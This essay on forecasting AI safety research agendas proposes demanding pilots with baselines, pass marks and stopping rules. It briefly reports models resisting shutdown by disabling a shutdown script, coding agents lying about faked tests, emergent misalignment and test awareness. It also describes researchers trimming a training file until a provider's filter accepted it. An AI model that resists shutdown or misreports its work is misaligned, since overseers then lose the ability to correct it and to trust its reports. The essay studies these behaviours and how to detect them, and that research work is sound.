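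A forecaster looking at a pilot also has earlier results to work from. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) showed models the previous experiments and scores from a project, then asked them to predict the next score. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that random variation between runs would allow.

Extra reading may do little to improve forecasts. In *rTaste* (2026), six models designed small follow-ups to recent papers and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold. When the models did their own reading and searching, their forecasts weren't measurably better than when they saw only the original paper and the plans. But the plans had to be detailed enough for someone else to carry out, so they may already have contained most of the useful information from that reading.

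### Replications and website tests

Researchers in other sciences have done better at forecasting whether an existing result would hold up. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which other teams repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and social science. Before the results came out, researchers used surveys and prediction markets to forecast whether 103 findings would replicate. Market forecasts were correct for 73% of the findings and survey forecasts for 66%. Always predicting failure would have been correct about 51% of the time.

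The markets' accuracy varied widely. They were right about 86% of the social science findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 61% of the economics findings. Since 61% of the economics findings replicated, predicting success every time would have been just as accurate. The forecasters were also too optimistic overall. The average market price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did.

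These forecasters could read the plan for the new study and the original paper, including its sample size and the strength of its evidence. A funder is in a similar position when judging from a pilot whether its main result will hold up in a larger test. But success at predicting that is not evidence that experts can tell whether the whole agenda will work.

Results from a much larger programme, SCORE, are consistent with this. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. PAA's summary of the programme, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), calls human experts "reasonably accurate" at forecasting which studies would replicate. The programme's automated systems did worse. In *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that they partly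 matched the experts' judgements but couldn't tell claims that replicated from those that didn't.

A later public contest used the same 0.25 baseline that makes Casper look better than it should. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat this baseline. In the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams beat it, but choosing each team's best model after seeing the results overstates how well the teams forecast.

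Experts can also agree strongly and be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested 15 specialists on A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors different versions of a web page to see which works better. The specialists were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Unlike the panels that judged AI research ideas, they agreed far more than chance would explain. Their opinions overlapped so much that all 15 together provided less information than two independent experts would.

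The specialists were right only 49.3% of the time when they felt sure, so their confidence was not a useful guide to their accuracy. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found a similar pattern in 384 expert ratings, where average confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 was 3.58 when the experts were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. A funder who finds that several experts confidently agree about an agenda has therefore learned little, unless those experts have a record of being right about similar questions.

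### From one result to a whole agenda

All of these forecasters answered questions that someone else had fixed in advance, but the questions that determine whether an agenda succeeds keep changing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, explained how his list of the field's main open problems had changed within a year. A forecaster in 2023 could have answered every question on the old list correctly and still missed the problems that mattered a year later.

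Errors also build up over a series of results. Suppose an agenda depends on five experiments, and a forecaster predicts the direction of each with 82% accuracy, as Opus 5.5 did on its small tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 37%. In practice, the forecaster can't list all five at the start, because researchers choose later experiments after seeing earlier results.

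Clear scores make forecasting and research easier, and safety research often lacks them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient at choosing experiments, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also say their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, which is most of a funder's job.

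Some important results surprise nearly everyone. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team ran a small survey before announcing the finding. The team asked people to predict what would happen to a model trained to write insecure code, and they did not expect the model to become broadly misaligned.

The discovery was partly luck. One team member recalls in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that the experiment came from a backlog of failed ones and was meant to test whether a model knew that it wrote insecure code. OpenAI's system had rejected the training file, so the researcher removed suspicious examples until it passed. The effect would have been very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. Then, for no reason they can remember, the researcher asked the model how aligned it was with human values. No 2023 forecast of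 the model organisms agenda could have included that question.

Even when a paper's main finding is known, its other experiments can be hard to predict. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* (2026) showed models the main finding of each of four safety papers and asked them to propose the other experiments. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, a follow-up to the work on emergent misalignment. Four papers are a small sample, and a proposal that didn't match a hidden experiment might still have been a good one. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models generate a simulated year of AI papers, which is closer to forecasting a field. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than real ones.

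Research agendas take so long to succeed or fail that it is hard to find out who forecasts them well. Christiano estimated that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The Brier score for that forecast will be 0.01 if ARC fails and 0.81 if it succeeds, but neither result would show whether 10% was a sensible estimate. You would need about 25 such forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish someone whose "10%" agendas succeed 10% of the time from someone whose "10%" agendas succeed 30% of the time. Casper got ten outcomes in 16 days because all his predictions were about one paper, but getting 25 outcomes for agendas could take much of a career.

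## How to set up a pilot that can change a decision

Funders can't reliably forecast whether an agenda will pay off, but they can ask for a pilot whose result is worth acting on, meaning one that good agendas would pass much more often than poor ones.

Suppose each of 1,000 agendas has a 10% chance of paying off, so about 100 are good and 900 are poor. If 70% of the good agendas and 20% of the poor ones would pass a demanding pilot, 70 good and 180 poor agendas pass. An agenda that passes then has a 28% chance of paying off (70 out of 250), and one that fails has a 4% chance (30 out of 750).

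If 90% of good agendas and 70% of poor ones would pass an easier pilot, a pass raises the chance that an agenda is good only from 10% to 12.5%. A failure would lower it to about 3.6%, but most agendas would pass, so the funder would usually learn very little.

Whether a pilot can change the decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose that expanding an agenda costs $1 million and the funder values a payoff at $5 million. Expansion is then worthwhile only if the chance of a payoff is above 20%. Passing the easy pilot doesn't raise the chance that high, so that pilot can't change the decision. Passing the demanding pilot does, and expansion then has an expected gain of $400,000. Since a quarter of agendas pass the demanding pilot, running it is worth up to $100,000. If the funder valued a payoff at $50 million, it should expand even after a failure, so neither pilot would be worth paying for.

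Nobody knows the pass rates for a real pilot, but a funder can ask how a poor agenda might pass. Iterated amplification, for instance, could pass its first experiments even if people couldn't split real tasks into smaller ones.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the agenda's final goal.
2. Choose a proxy task on which success would change your mind.
3. List the strongest simple baselines.
4. Write down the result you expect and a stopping rule.
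5. Run the pilot, starting with the part most likely to fail.
6. If it fails, work out whether the failure is structural or one of execution.
7. Expand, repair, narrow or stop.

### A proxy task that a useless method can't pass

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave much of this advice in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of its examples is an agenda to detect deception in future AI systems. A possible proxy task is to detect lies that today's models tell in ordinary use, such as a coding agent's false answer when someone asks whether it faked its tests.

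The team checks a proxy by imagining that they have succeeded at it. If that success wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the final goal, they need a different proxy. For example, a deception detector might score perfectly by looking for admissions such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning, yet miss a model that deceives strategically. It helps to list such shortcuts before the pilot and change the task to rule them out.

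In the coding example, researchers could take a shortcut and write a few lines of code to compare the agent's claim with a log of the commands it ran. This would catch nearly every false claim about tests but wouldn't help with lies that leave no log. The researchers could therefore use the log to label the examples and hide it from the detector. The DeepMind team allows conditions of this kind. For example, to imitate a future in which people can't judge a model's work, researchers could agree not to read the model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model.

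Researchers would also have to separate lies from honest mistakes, which may take longer than building the lie detector. The team thinks postponing work on lie detection until better natural examples exist would be reasonable. Some problems are easier to measure. Anthropic points to public benchmarks for deception and jailbreaks, but counts scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge among tasks that are hard to supervise.

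### Try the simple methods first

The DeepMind team recommends spending a few days on simple methods before building anything complicated. Researchers can prompt the model, read its reasoning, write the start of its reply, train a linear probe or steer its activations. For the lie detector, they might ask the agent again or have another model read the conversation.

Sometimes researchers only need to read a model's reasoning and test a change to its instructions. One team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's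 Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

Baselines matter most when an agenda offers a new method. If it offers an explanation instead, researchers can test one of its predictions. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team suspected that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to backtrack and reconsider. They had a version without this training write the answers while the trained one only signalled when to backtrack, and this recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The prediction was about the models' behaviour, so people could check it without accepting the researchers' account of what happens inside them.

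### Agree on the pass mark in advance

Researchers can agree on a result and still disagree about whether it is good enough. This is easier to settle before anyone has a result to defend. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants discussed how much of a model's performance an explanation should account for. One participant cited work that explained 77% of what a component of a small model contributes, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. Another thought that explanations of large models might need to reach about 99%. By a rough estimate, losing 2% of GPT-4's performance on this measure would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, so a 90% explanation could leave out everything that made GPT-4 dangerous.

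For the lie detector, an illustrative pass mark might be to catch 80% of lies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest reports. The detector would have to do this on an agent it wasn't trained on, and catch at least 10 percentage points more lies than the best simple method at the same rate of false alarms. Testing on more lies makes it less likely that a weaker detector passes by luck. A detector that really catches 70% of lies would reach the 80% mark about one time in 13 if tested on 50 lies, but less than one time in 500 if tested on 200.

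The researchers should also write down what they expect and how confident they are, so they notice a surprise like the one in DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders.

### Stopping rules

Even a demanding pilot becomes easy to pass if a team can keep adjusting its method until it succeeds. Suppose the team in the earlier example gets three independent attempts at the demanding pilot. About 97% of good agendas and 49% of poor ones would pass at least once, so a pass would raise the chance of a payoff only to 18%, below the 20% the funder needed. A stopping rule should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as the time and money.

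The DeepMind team aims to spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration. Researchers can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end they look for a proxy task that can confirm what they think they have learned, ideally with help from somebody outside the project. If they can't find one, they may set one more fixed period, after which they should move on. Nanda, who leads the team, says it is important to "fail fast" because most things a researcher could try are not fruitful.

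The two-week limit applies to one line of exploration, so funders shouldn't expect a whole agenda to prove itself that quickly. A team can try another approach to the same problem. The DeepMind team also accepts that some work, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer. In another project the DeepMind team supervised, the researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They kept that goal after several methods failed, and eventually found one that worked.

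The order of the experiments affects how soon a team can stop. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the task that provides the most information for the time it takes. Suppose a project has two five-day parts that both have to work, one with a 40% chance of working and the other with a 90% chance. Starting with the riskier part takes seven days on average, compared with nine and a half for starting with the safer part, because the team usually stops after the first five days.

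For the lie detector, a plan might allow two weeks to collect 200 clear lies, six weeks for the pilot, and three weeks for one repair. If the researchers couldn't find enough lies, they would stop and wait for a better source.

### Expand, repair, narrow or stop

When a pilot fails, the researchers should first ask whether a method that fully achieved the final goal would also have failed. If so, the problem lies with the proxy task, as it partly did for Redwood's injury classifier.

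If the proxy task was fair, the team can test whether poor execution caused the failure. The team names the choice it suspects was at fault, predicts how much changing it will help, makes the change and tests again on new examples. If the result doesn't improve as predicted, that explanation no longer counts in the agenda's favour. If it improves only partly, the team still has to explain the remaining gap.

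If a structural flaw affects only some uses, the team can narrow its goal to the unaffected uses. The lie-detector pilot could lead to any of the four decisions.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches the pass mark on an unfamiliar agent | The method may work more widely | Expand, starting with agents trained to hide their lies |
| It works on familiar agents but not on a new one | The training data covered too few agents | Repair once, then test on another new agent |
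| It catches lies about tests but not about other subjects | The method depends on features of coding work | Narrow the goal to coding agents |
| Another model does as well by reading the conversation | The new method adds nothing here | Stop, and use the simpler method |
| It detects false statements, whether or not the agent knows they are false | The method measures truth instead of honesty | Stop, unless a redesign removes the flaw |

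Some checks take little enough work that a team can run them before the pilot. A team that plans to use debate, for example, can measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does.

### When there is nothing to run yet

A theoretical agenda can fail even if it has no model to test. One participant in the 2023 dialogue suggested that an approach should have either a way to check it against reality or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. The participant didn't think every project needed a detailed plan, but was concerned about work that had neither a check nor an argument.

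A pilot can test a proposal by looking for a counterexample, as in ARC's builder-breaker game. Christiano describes the same approach in *My research methodology*, where he guessed he had a 25% to 50% chance of finding a proposal that survived. He would also count explaining why no proposal could survive as a success.

A counterexample needs checking too. One proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data as well as the AI's own model. Christiano's counterexample was an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. A model people could understand would need all the same details plus a translation into familiar concepts. The translation wouldn't improve its predictions, so the search wouldn't favor including it.

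He then noticed that the story was impossible as told, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. But a weaker version of the objection held, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler but still alien to people. If he had stopped at either of the first two steps, he would have accepted a faulty counterexample or dismissed a real problem.

A proof can also serve as the test if it covers the claim the agenda depends on. A funder should ask what the proof assumes and which experiment could check those assumptions. The debate theorems, for example, assume that judges answer small questions correctly.

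A third option is to build the pilot around a claim that could be shown to be false by a set date. ARC has challenged researchers to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the network's weights many times and averaging the error over the altered copies. The challenge has no deadline, but a funder could add one, such as the end of August 2027, when Christiano's 12-month period for finding out whether the approach has failed would end.

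ARC's public contest on random networks is another useful test because entrants may use any method, including sampling. The networks in the first round have eight hidden layers, and ARC says its own methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC strongly expects the best entry to avoid sampling, so a winning entry that relied on sampling would count against its view. It also warns that entrants could cheat the program that counts their arithmetic, so someone has to check the winning entries.

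Tests can be too hard as well as too easy. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the DeepMind team by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely. It reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures available. If good and poor agendas all fail a test, a failure leaves the chance of a payoff unchanged at 10%.

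Researchers therefore use weaker measures, such as how small a part of a network is enough to explain one behaviour. In 2022 an explanation of a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer method trains special models that are easier to understand.

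### When to continue after a failed pilot

Critics object that researchers can game a proxy task, or that the task can stop tracking the goal. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability research is judged in two ways, by how well it helps people understand models and by how much it improves a chosen measure. The second tends to take over because it is easier to assess. Research into a model's internals then has to compete with methods that need fewer resources, and whichever method does best on the measure survives, even if it teaches researchers nothing about the model.

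The DeepMind team agrees that proxies can drift, and advises researchers to keep looking for ways theirs could mislead them. One way to guard against this is to tune on one measure and judge the result by another. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude to stop it from noticing tests, it made sense to tune the steering to suppress that awareness, but tuning it to produce more misbehaviour would have ruined the test.

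Yogesh's objection is strongest for agendas whose stated goal is understanding. A funder should keep funding such an agenda after it loses to a simple baseline if its explanations have led to correct predictions that other people didn't expect. For other agendas that lose, a funder should continue if a method that achieved the goal would also have failed the pilot and the team can specify a better proxy task before trying its method on it.

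Another objection is that important discoveries often came from work with no stated path to use. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But the team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of work. The famous examples are also a biased sample, since people forget the naturalists whose curiosity led nowhere.

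A strict two-week rule could end good projects. Researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. That finding led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has unusually good judgement and early access to models that few people have studied.

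A funder should keep funding exploratory work after a failed pilot if the work is cheap and the researchers have a record of finding things that others later confirmed. The funder should set aside part of the budget for such work in advance, because otherwise people can use Darwin's example to justify more funding after any failed pilot.

Early tests can also lead researchers to abandon ideas that only need better models. An unpromising test of human feedback on language models in 2017, for example, might have ended that work. The DeepMind team says that before 2025, apart from minor cases, nobody had observed models changing their behaviour because they noticed they were being tested. A pilot on suppressing this behaviour before then would have had almost no examples to work with. The team usually recommends waiting when the available proxies are very poor, and gives the example of detecting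 deception in future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

If a pilot fails because today's models lack an ability, the decision can be to wait. The researchers name that ability, keep their data and code, and run the pilot again when a model has it. In the meantime, the funder should continue the work at a small scale if results already improve on models that have more of the ability, and otherwise pause it until the pilot can run again. If the failure is structural, better models are a poor reason to continue.
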